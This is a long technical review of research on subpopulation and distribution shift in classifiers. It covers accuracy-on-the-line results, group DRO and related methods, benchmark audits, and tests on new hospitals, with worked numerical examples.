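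### A curve between majority and minority accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied subpopulation shift by training 500 models with ERM on each of six image datasets. Three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, contain a spurious correlation. The other three contain a rare subpopulation but no link between subpopulation and label.

In the datasets with a spurious correlation, the plot of minority accuracy against majority accuracy was curved. Over part of the range, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose, but past a turning point the two rose together. The probit transform did not straighten this curve, although it straightened the milder curves in the datasets without a spurious correlation.

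To test whether the spurious correlation causes the bend, Liang and colleagues trained models to tell things that fly from things that don't in pictures of planes, birds, cars and horses. They varied how strongly being a vehicle or an animal predicted the label, but always used 10,000 images and kept the totals for each label and each attribute fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger.

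An overall accuracy can hide much of this bend. Suppose that the majority makes up 90% of the training distribution and 50% of the shifted test set. If a model's majority accuracy is M and its minority accuracy is m, then

in-distribution accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

out-of-distribution accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m

Here are four invented models on a curve like the one Liang and colleagues found:

| Model | Majority | Minority | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
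|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 44% | 76.4% | 62.0% |
| B | 85% | 41% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| C | 90% | 44% | 85.4% | 67.0% |
| D | 95% | 55% | 91.0% | 75.0% |

From A to C, minority accuracy falls and then returns to its starting value, while OOD accuracy rises by five points. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.96, so a plot of those columns alone would make each model look more robust than the one before.

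Under these formulas, if minority accuracy changes by s points for each extra point of majority accuracy, OOD accuracy changes by (0.5 + 0.5s)/(0.9 + 0.1s) points for each extra point of in-distribution accuracy. This ratio is positive whenever s is above −1, so a model can lose up to one point on the minority for every point it gains on the majority without lowering its OOD accuracy.

The curve also appeared when Liang and colleagues trained models on one of the datasets, MetaShift, with group DRO and two other robust methods. Majority and minority accuracy were therefore still related non-linearly across the models trained with group DRO, although the method may still have raised minority accuracy.

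The curve also causes errors in a popular method that estimates OOD accuracy without labels, using how often pairs of models agree. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the method's estimates were consistently too high. Models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong.

These results show that accuracy on the line is not universal. They are weaker evidence about natural data, because researchers deliberately built the spurious correlations into these datasets. The straight lines in the other three datasets fit the optimistic view that natural benchmarks show lines because they contain few harmful shortcuts.

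### Inverse relations on real data

Teney and colleagues found cases where higher in-distribution accuracy coincided with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Their main example was Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, froze the features and refitted the last layer for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, longer refitting slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals seen in training and lowered it on the new one.

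The pattern was faint because ordinary training produces models with a narrow range of accuracies. To widen the range, the researchers trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that pushed each layer to use different features from the others. Some of the resulting classifiers were less accurate in distribution but more accurate at the new hospital than any produced by ERM. As in-distribution accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose and then fell.

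Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such declines because of the models they compared. When they restricted their own data to the ERM classifiers from the tenth epoch and put all ten networks in one plot, the decline disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, the same pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. A study that first picks the model with the best in-distribution accuracy has the same problem, because it discards the models that could reveal a trade-off.

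They also tested five other datasets, using standard training methods and recording accuracy after every epoch. Four showed some inverse relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, including Waterbirds and a collection of arXiv papers whose test set comes from a later period. On both, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy. The same problem makes group labels in the validation set so valuable.

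The evidence is uneven. The ERM classifiers on Camelyon17 have very similar in-distribution accuracies, and the clearest declines come from a penalty that few developers would use. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common inverse relations are, but their examples show that a developer can't assume a positive relation on a new task.

### Label noise and irrelevant features

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified conditions that can make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy negative. In one experiment, they trained small networks on a version of Coloured MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell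 as in-distribution accuracy rose when many were wrong.

They found the same with more than 400 networks on satellite images, where they had added a correlation between region and label:

| Training labels | Networks fit every training label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

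The networks in the last row were narrower, had stronger regularisation or stopped training early. So wrong labels did the most damage when the networks memorised them.

The core features indicate the correct label, so a classifier can memorise a wrong label only by putting weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct one. These weights do little harm while the nuisance features vary as they did in training, but a distribution shift can move many of these features in a harmful direction at once.

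Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers. For example, suppose that no correctly classified positive example scores above 1, and that each nuisance feature the classifier uses has a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that the shift moves each of these features against the classifier by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift then flips a correct positive prediction with a probability of at least 34% if the classifier uses 30 nuisance features, 71% if it uses 40 and 99.9% if it uses 100.

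More training data can raise in-distribution accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. This happened in simulations with noisy labels, where larger training sets contained more wrong labels to memorise and the classifier spread its weight over more nuisance features. With correct labels, more data raised both accuracies.

This agrees with the earlier research on overparameterised models, where memorising minority examples did harm and early stopping helped. But on both image datasets, a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to make the relation negative.

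### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

A model's reliance on a spurious correlation may not reduce its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, because the correlation still helps on the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is true of most popular OOD benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives such a condition, which is that the non-causal correlations must reverse out of distribution or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

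A small example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label be −1 or 1. The core feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature equals b times the label plus the same amount of noise, with b = 1 in training. One classifier uses only the core feature, and its accuracy is always 84.1%. Another adds the two features together, and its accuracy is Φ((1 + b)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

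| Spurious signal b in the test data | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| 0 (no correlation) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The two classifiers have equal out-of-distribution accuracy when b is about 0.41. Above that value, the classifier that uses the spurious feature is better both in and out of distribution, so using the shortcut would improve the benchmark score. Below it, the same classifier is better in distribution but worse out of distribution. A shift that meets the condition is therefore incompatible with accuracy on the line, because greater reliance on the spurious feature raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers out-of-distribution accuracy.

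The example may also explain why spurious correlations alone did not produce an inverse relation in the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues. The correlation was weaker in their Coloured MNIST test set, but perhaps not weak enough.

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading OOD datasets. Most still showed accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations and that only a few are well specified. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

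Coloured MNIST in its original form meets the condition, because its test environment reverses the correlation. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), adding another environment with mostly reversed colours made standard methods' accuracies much more similar across environments, but adding one with a weaker version of the usual correlation did not.

The audit changes how to interpret comparisons of methods on DomainBed and WILDS. If relying on spurious features raises a model's score on a benchmark, ERM can score well while relying on them, and group DRO can score poorly even if it reduces that reliance.

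Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test of a benchmark, however, because it also depends on the models. Suppose every model adds the two features with equal weight, but some models extract a clearer core signal, of strength c instead of 1. With a fully reversed correlation, their probit accuracies are (c + 1)/√2 in distribution and (c − 1)/√2 out of distribution. These points form a perfect line with a slope of 1, although every model relies on the spurious feature and loses accuracy out of distribution. The line disappears only if the models differ enough in how much they use that feature.

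Optimists can reply that if most natural shifts leave spurious correlations partly intact, benchmarks with accuracy on the line may be a fair sample of what models will meet, and using the correlation is then sensible. The audit shows that these benchmarks can't test for a certain failure, but it can't show how often that failure happens in use. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen is concerned with critical situations, where researchers too readily assume that standard training on very large datasets will be enough.

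### Subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark can also show accuracy on the line overall while some of its examples show the reverse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
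2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a number of examples, S, and give every OOD example a selection weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to S.

They used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The table lists the largest subsets they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the probit accuracies follow a line, while Spearman's uses only the models' ranks, so a few outlying models affect it less. PACS contains drawings and photographs of objects, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs.

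| OOD test set | Pearson, all examples | Share selected | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
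| PACS | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

All seven full test sets show accuracy on the line, so by that criterion none qualifies as a test for spurious correlations. The Camelyon17 result is surprising because Miller and colleagues found no clear line there, and Teney and colleagues found cases where accuracy on the new distribution fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The 944 models in the new study are more varied, and differences between weak and strong models can outweigh a decline among similar ones.

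Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions are the same with Spearman's correlation. But Spearman's correlation is positive on these subsets for PACS and hospital 5, which suggests that outlying models produce the negative Pearson values. The results for X-rays and CivilComments are much more convincing.

A negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. Suppose one model gets 70% of the selected X-rays and 60% of the others right, and a better model gets 69% and 85%. The selected X-rays make up 77% of the images, so overall accuracy is about 68% for the first model and 73% for the better one. Many such pairs could give a strongly negative correlation on the selected images, yet few hospitals would prefer the weaker model.

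### Whether selection alone could produce these subsets

OODSelect searches for examples on which models' accuracy is negatively correlated with their ordinary accuracy, so it could find some by chance. Suppose a strong model is right on 80% of images and a weak one on 60%, and their errors are independent. The weak model is then right and the strong one wrong on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the images. Someone who selected only these images would report 0% accuracy for the strong model and 100% for the weak one, although the images have nothing special in common.

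This kind of luck doesn't carry over to new models. Another strong model and another weak one, whose errors are independent of the first pair's, would still score 80% and 60% on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations in the table. Because this last group played no part in the selection, luck with particular models can't explain a strong negative correlation within it.

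Similar networks can make similar errors, so dividing the models at random might not be strict enough. Salaudeen and colleagues also ran a test that kept whole families of architectures apart, using ResNets, for example, only for selection or only for measurement. The strength of the correlation changed, but it remained negative on the X-rays, the dataset with the strongest effect.

They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the examples that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than collect difficult images. For 7,500 X-rays, the correlation was −0.98 with OODSelect and −0.44 with the most misclassified images. But for subsets of 5,000 at hospital 5, it was −0.43 with OODSelect and −0.44 with the most misclassified images,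 so difficulty might explain that result.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to classify it as healthy, which counts as an error. Weak models that guess will often match the wrong label. Mislabelled images could produce a negative correlation on any new set of models, even without a spurious feature. The comparison with the most misclassified images doesn't exclude this, because mislabelled images that weak models often get "right" would not be among the most misclassified.

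One result counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets, and the correlations on the selected images were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't show such models are robust, since both sets of images may be new to the models, or both familiar.

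There is less evidence about what the selected images have in common. The selected X-rays contain almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set (39% and 38%), so OODSelect did not simply favour one class. They differ from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in the presence of medical devices and in one category of pleural disease, which rises from 61% to 68%. With 55,000 images, even small differences are statistically significant, and none of these identifies the feature that causes the models' errors. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically generated descriptions for the photograph datasets, such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent.

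Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random subsets would. This shows that the search is stable, as expected when it optimises the same quantity over the same examples, but it doesn't show that the images share a meaning.

The method also holds out no examples. It assigns a weight to each image in a fixed test set and gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the affected group. The subsets are therefore good evidence that an average can conceal a consistent reversal, but weaker evidence that spurious correlations cause the reversal. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings says, with suitable care, that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of aggregation, where the preprint has "is often".

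A hospital that cares only about its average accuracy could still reasonably choose the model with the best in-distribution score, but a hospital that needs to protect every kind of patient could not rely on that score. OODSelect wouldn't provide the training groups that group DRO requires, because it finds its subsets after training, using labelled data from the new hospital, and the training data may contain no corresponding group.

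## Tests on distributions absent from training, 2021 to 2026

The most direct test of whether protecting minority groups helps on new distributions is to train a network on known groups and evaluate it on data that no mixture of those groups covers. Researchers have done this by changing what a group contains, adding a second shortcut, moving objects to new backgrounds, increasing noise and using data from different hospitals. Group DRO performed well in a few of these tests but gained little or nothing in most. The results seem to depend largely on which label the new content was associated with in training.

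### Changes inside a minority group

In 2025, Jo and colleagues altered one minority group in each of three datasets:

- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training, such as mallards and grebes, and all seabirds in testing, such as gulls and pelicans. The three mislabelled species got their correct labels.
- In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training, and all of them wore glasses in testing.
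- In Coloured MNIST, the red digits with label 1 were upright in training and turned by 90 degrees in testing.

They compared four established methods with a new one of their own, hierarchical DRO. Among the four, LISA trains on blends of two images that share a label or a spurious attribute, and DFR uses only training images for its refit. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Coloured MNIST, usual | Coloured MNIST, altered | CelebA, usual | CelebA, altered | Waterbirds, altered |
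|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 42.9% | 89.3% | 60.6% | 79.1% |
| DFR | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% | 89.2% |
| PDE | 72.6% | 65.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% | 84.4% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 93.7% |

A fair comparison between the usual and altered Waterbirds test sets needs corrected labels for both, and Jo and colleagues report such results for two methods. Group DRO fell from 94.1% on the usual set to 91.7% on the altered one, and hierarchical DRO fell from 95.1% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the four established methods each lost about 30 points. PDE had the best score on the usual CelebA test set and the second worst on the altered one.

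The rest of the training data probably explains why performance fell so much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Gulls and pelicans still appeared in training as waterbirds on water, so a network that had learned to recognise them there only had to recognise them in front of a forest. In CelebA, once the training set contained no blond men in glasses, every man in glasses had the label "not blond". Glasses therefore became a new shortcut, which gave the wrong answer for blond men who wore them. Group DRO couldn't correct for this because it grouped images by hair colour and gender but not by glasses.

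Heatmaps of the networks' predictions fit this explanation, showing the group DRO network relying on the face or the glasses instead of the hair. But Jo and colleagues chose images that group DRO got wrong and their own method got right, so the heatmaps don't show how common this mistake was. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the altered test group is probably small, and the published spread of about three points for group DRO reflects only differences between training runs.

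### Adding uncertainty within groups

Hierarchical DRO widens group DRO's uncertainty set. The set still contains every mixture of the groups, but each group's own distribution can now change too:

𝒬 = { Σ q_g Q_g : q_g ≥ 0, Σ q_g = 1 and W(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g }

W is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. Jo and colleagues use a version in which no example may move further than ε_g. They measure distance between the network's features rather than pixels, and they keep each example's label fixed. An f-divergence would not work here, because reweighting images of blond men without glasses cannot produce an image of a blond man with glasses.

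The radius ε_g equals ε/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, so smaller groups get more protection. In standard Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is 7.9 times the radius for landbirds on land. Jo and colleagues add one operation to group DRO's training algorithm. After drawing an example and computing its features, the algorithm moves the features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss. If they are then further than ε_g from their starting point, it pulls them back to that distance. It then uses the moved features to update the group's weight and the network.

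In a two-class network whose last layer computes a score w·z from the features z, the worst possible move of z within group g's radius ε_g lowers the margin by ε_g‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is 2 and the radius for waterbirds on land is 0.5, the network needs a margin above 1 to classify such a bird correctly after the worst move. For a landbird on land, a margin above 0.13 is enough.

The new penalty depends on the network, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size is constant. Training can therefore lower the new penalty by making the network's output less sensitive to its features.

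Most of the method's extra computation is in tuning. Jo and colleagues report no running times, but the extra gradient only passes through the last layer, so it should add little time to each training step. They choose ε without seeing the altered test data. To do this, they arrange each group's training images along a line so that similar images are close together, then hold out first one end and then the other for validation. For waterbirds on land, one end contained mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones. Trying their eight values of ε takes sixteen training runs, and other settings need tuning as well. Like group DRO, the method also needs a group label for every training image.

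On the usual test sets, hierarchical DRO and group DRO scored within about a point of each other, so those results would have given little reason to prefer either. On the altered CelebA test set, hierarchical DRO scored 12.3 points higher than group DRO but still 18.3 points below its own usual score. A ball around a training image in feature space covers a blond man in glasses only if adding glasses changes the features slightly.

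*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* tests a similar method on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The six groups combine race (White, Black or other) with income. All levels of education were equally common in the training data but kept their natural proportions in the test data. Over ten trials, average worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. The spreads of the last two results, about four and six points, overlap.

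In a further experiment, people above a certain level of education made up between 10% and 90% of the test data. Worst-group accuracy was about 40% to 45% for group DRO and 60% to 63% for the new method. These figures use the new method's best penalty setting, and group DRO has no such setting to choose. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the new method stayed above 58% at every setting in the first experiment.

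The education shift happens within groups only because the groups are not defined by education. If they were defined by both education and income, the same shift would change only the groups' proportions, which group DRO covers. A developer who records the right attribute may therefore not need a new method.

Developers who don't know which attribute matters can check for subpopulations on which a model performs badly before they use it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a model's average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the data. The user names attributes such as age and race but doesn't have to divide people into groups. If the share is 5%, the procedure predicts each person's loss from the attributes and averages the loss over the 5% with the highest predictions, correcting for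 errors in those predictions. It can only find weaknesses on people in the evaluation data, so it would not have revealed the problem with glasses if no blond man in that data wore them.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, which its group labels record. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test what happens when there are two. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of the images in each class have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

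The two correlations are independent within each class, so both cues match the class in 90.25% of the training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 4,000 training images per class, so neither cue matches in ten images per class. The validation and test sets contain all the combinations in equal proportions.

Li and colleagues trained networks with labels for the background, the object or both. They report how far accuracy drops when a cue is unusual for the class. The table converts these drops into accuracies:

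| Method | Attributes labelled in training | Training proportions | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling groups | background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
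| Subsampling groups | both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Group DRO relied less on whichever cue was labelled, background or object, and much more on the other. This follows from the objective. When the groups combine car type and background, the object still matches the car in 95% of every group. A classifier that looked only at the object would have an accuracy of 95% on all four groups, so the objective does not discourage relying on the object. The harm is too large to be noise. The test set has 500 images, about 125 for each combination of usual and unusual cues, so most of these accuracies have standard errors of two to four points.

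Group DRO with background labels improved accuracy by about 11 points on images with two unusual cues, which were the hardest for ERM, but accuracy fell by 17 points on images where only the object was unusual. A researcher who looked only at worst-group accuracy across the eight groups would probably have recorded progress and missed the drop.

With both labels, group DRO raised accuracy on images with two unusual cues from 28.4% to 75.2%. It did about as well as ERM on images with only one unusual cue. Subsampling reduced the differences between groups further, but its overall accuracy was low, probably because cutting every group to ten images leaves only 80 for training.

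Methods that infer groups from early mistakes had the same difficulty, because networks learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, an ERM network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. With a one-epoch first stage, JTT's accuracy was 87.8% on images with an unusual background and 82.6% on images with an unusual object. With a two-epoch first stage, the figures were 71.3% and 89.3%. The careful tuning that Joshi and colleagues recommend can reduce this trade-off, but someone still has to know about both shortcuts to label the validation set.

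Li and colleagues' own remedy needs a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images. It creates altered images for each shortcut, for example by swapping backgrounds between classes, and trains a separate last layer on each kind of alteration. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the last layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this network was at least 90.8% accurate on every combination of usual and unusual cues. The method gives no comparable protection against a shortcut missing from the list.

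The same trade-off is less clear in natural photographs. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark also raised an ERM network's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. The gain was 36 points after training on images with altered textures, and Li and colleagues count this larger gain as greater reliance on the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three images.

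### New pairings of object and background

Spawrious, from Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), is an image dataset for distinguishing four breeds of dog in front of six backgrounds. No test image shows a pairing of breed and background that occurs in training. Lynch and colleagues generated 152,064 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and used a captioning model to discard those without a recognisable dog.

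Spawrious has two kinds of correlation, each at three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures use a background common to all breeds. In the easiest version, bulldogs appear mostly in deserts and Labradors mostly on dirt, and the test set swaps these two backgrounds.

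In the many-to-many versions, each pair of breeds appears with a pair of backgrounds in training. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on beaches and in snow, while Labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The test set swaps the background pairs. A classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong in five of the six versions. In the remaining version, the test set also shows corgis in snow, a background absent from training.

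The table gives test accuracies for a pretrained ResNet-50. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's features.

| Version | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
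| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Average | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.5% |

Every method scored 98% or 99% on new images from the training distribution. The test scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, so even the ERM network must have used the dogs to some extent. Its mistakes show that it also used the background. In the hard one-to-one version, for instance, it often labelled dachshunds in snow as Labradors, the breed it had seen in snow during training.

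Group DRO beat ERM by only 2.4 points on average, far less than on Waterbirds. Its groups were the two training environments. In the one-to-one versions, at least 87% of the pictures in any mixture of these environments show a dog against its breed's usual background, but no test picture does. Grouping by breed and background would not have covered the test set either, because none of its combinations appear in training.

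CORAL's larger gain shows that some training methods can help beyond the mixtures that group DRO protects. The comparison may favour such methods slightly, because Lynch and colleagues used ERM's performance to classify pairings as easy, medium or hard. The ranking also depends on the network. MMD-AAE, another method that aligns features between environments, had the best average with the smaller ResNet-18 but barely matched ERM with ResNet-50.

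### Stronger shifts of the same kind

A network that copes with one degree of shift can fail at a slightly greater one. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added random noise to MNIST digits at ten levels, with a standard deviation that rises by 0.08 per level on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean digits and level 1, using ERM and more than 20 other methods. For each method, the table shows the average accuracy of the three networks, out of 20, that did best at level 4:

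| Method | Small network, level 4 | Small network, level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 54.8% |
| Group DRO | 74.0% | 29.9% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 76.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 26.6% |

Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores, and Mixup trains on blends of images. With ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling differed by 0.4 points at level 4 and by almost 22 at level 6, so testing only at level 4 would have missed most of the gap. Mixup was the best of these four methods with the small network and the worst at level 6 with ResNet-50. Group DRO never beat ERM by more than a few points in these tests, and it was much worse with ResNet-50. Group DRO's objective gives no protection at level 4, because no mixture of clean and level 1 digits contains digits that noisy.

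Li and colleagues also trained networks on clean images and one strongly shifted set, then tested them on the degrees of shift in between. Training on very noisy digits generally helped with milder noise, but training on steeply rotated digits could make networks worse on slightly rotated ones. For photographs made to look dark and grainy, training on a moderate shift helped with milder shifts, but training on an extreme shift lowered accuracy even on the original photographs.

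If the training groups are upright digits and digits turned by 80 degrees, no mixture of them contains a digit turned by 40, so group DRO's guarantee doesn't cover the angles in between. Extra training domains can fill such gaps. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) found that, on rotated digits, more domains helped ERM when the test rotation was in the middle of the training rotations, though there was little further gain beyond about seven domains. More domains did not necessarily help when the test rotation was outside the training range.

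### New hospitals and regions

Hospitals provide a more realistic test because patients, equipment and labelling can all change together. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with group DRO and six other methods on two kinds of medical data:

- Intensive-care records of 30,680 patients, with the task of predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours. They trained on the US Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South.
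- Chest X-rays, with training on two American datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and testing on PadChest, which comes from outside the United States.

Group DRO's groups were the training regions or X-ray datasets. The table gives AUCs at the test site, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training sites:

| Task | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | ERM trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
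| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Eight findings on chest X-rays | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.841 |

The intensive-care result is weak evidence about robustness, because ERM did at least as well with data from other regions as with data from the South. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South was probably not out-of-distribution for this task. On the X-rays, performance did drop at the new site. Group DRO did not clearly reduce this drop, since its lead of 0.007 on pneumonia is far smaller than the spread of about 0.05 between trials. CORAL looked better on pneumonia but not on the eight findings together.

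To create a stronger shift, the researchers added a column to the intensive-care data containing a corrupted copy of the outcome. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, but for 90% in the South. ERM's AUC fell from 0.879 without the column to 0.305 with it, which is worse than chance. Group DRO's was 0.317, and the best of the eight methods reached only 0.400.

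Changing the data used to choose the settings helped far more than changing the training method. Zhang and colleagues had set aside patients with no recorded region, for whom the copy was wrong half the time. When they chose the settings using these patients, ERM reached 0.678 and group DRO 0.677. This fits the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where much of the benefit of group labels came from using them in validation. A hospital could benefit this way only if it had data in which the correlation was already weaker.

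In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the patient's sex a shortcut. They discarded patients so that 80% of the men and 5% of the women remaining in the Midwest data had died, with weaker versions of the same pattern in the other training regions. In the South, 10% of the men and 50% of the women had died. ERM's AUC was 0.766 and group DRO's was 0.776, compared with 0.886 for a network trained on data from the South. Giving the networks each patient's sex as an input lowered ERM's AUC to 0.652 and group DRO's to 0.657.

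They also measured fairness at the new site by comparing how often the models correctly identified male and female patients who died. Few models had a significantly smaller gap between the sexes than ERM, and those that did were much less accurate overall than ERM.

Group DRO might have done much better in this experiment with different groups. Discarding patients at random by sex and outcome changes only how common each combination is. If the groups had been the four combinations of sex and outcome, group DRO's uncertainty set would have included the altered proportions in the South, apart from any regional differences. No mixture of the three training regions had those proportions, because men were more likely to die than women in all three. The experiment is evidence against using hospitals or regions as groups when the shortcut is a patient attribute, but it doesn't test group DRO with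 labels for that attribute.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and the limits of the theory

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason why ERM is so hard to beat in such comparisons. They call mixtures of the training domains interpolation and combinations with some negative weights extrapolation. They object to judging a method by a single worst-case test, because nobody expects an adversary to choose the next hospital. In their model, a learner meets a series of test distributions and can update its parameters after each one. An adversary picks the distributions, and the learner's regret after T rounds is

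R_T = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ)

where f_t is the expected loss on the distribution in round t, θ_t is the learner's choice for that round, and both sums run over all T rounds. Regret is therefore the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model, chosen with hindsight.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that extrapolation is much harder to compute than interpolation but does not need much more data. They also proved that ERM, or a version with added noise, achieves the best worst-case rate of regret possible for both without further assumptions.

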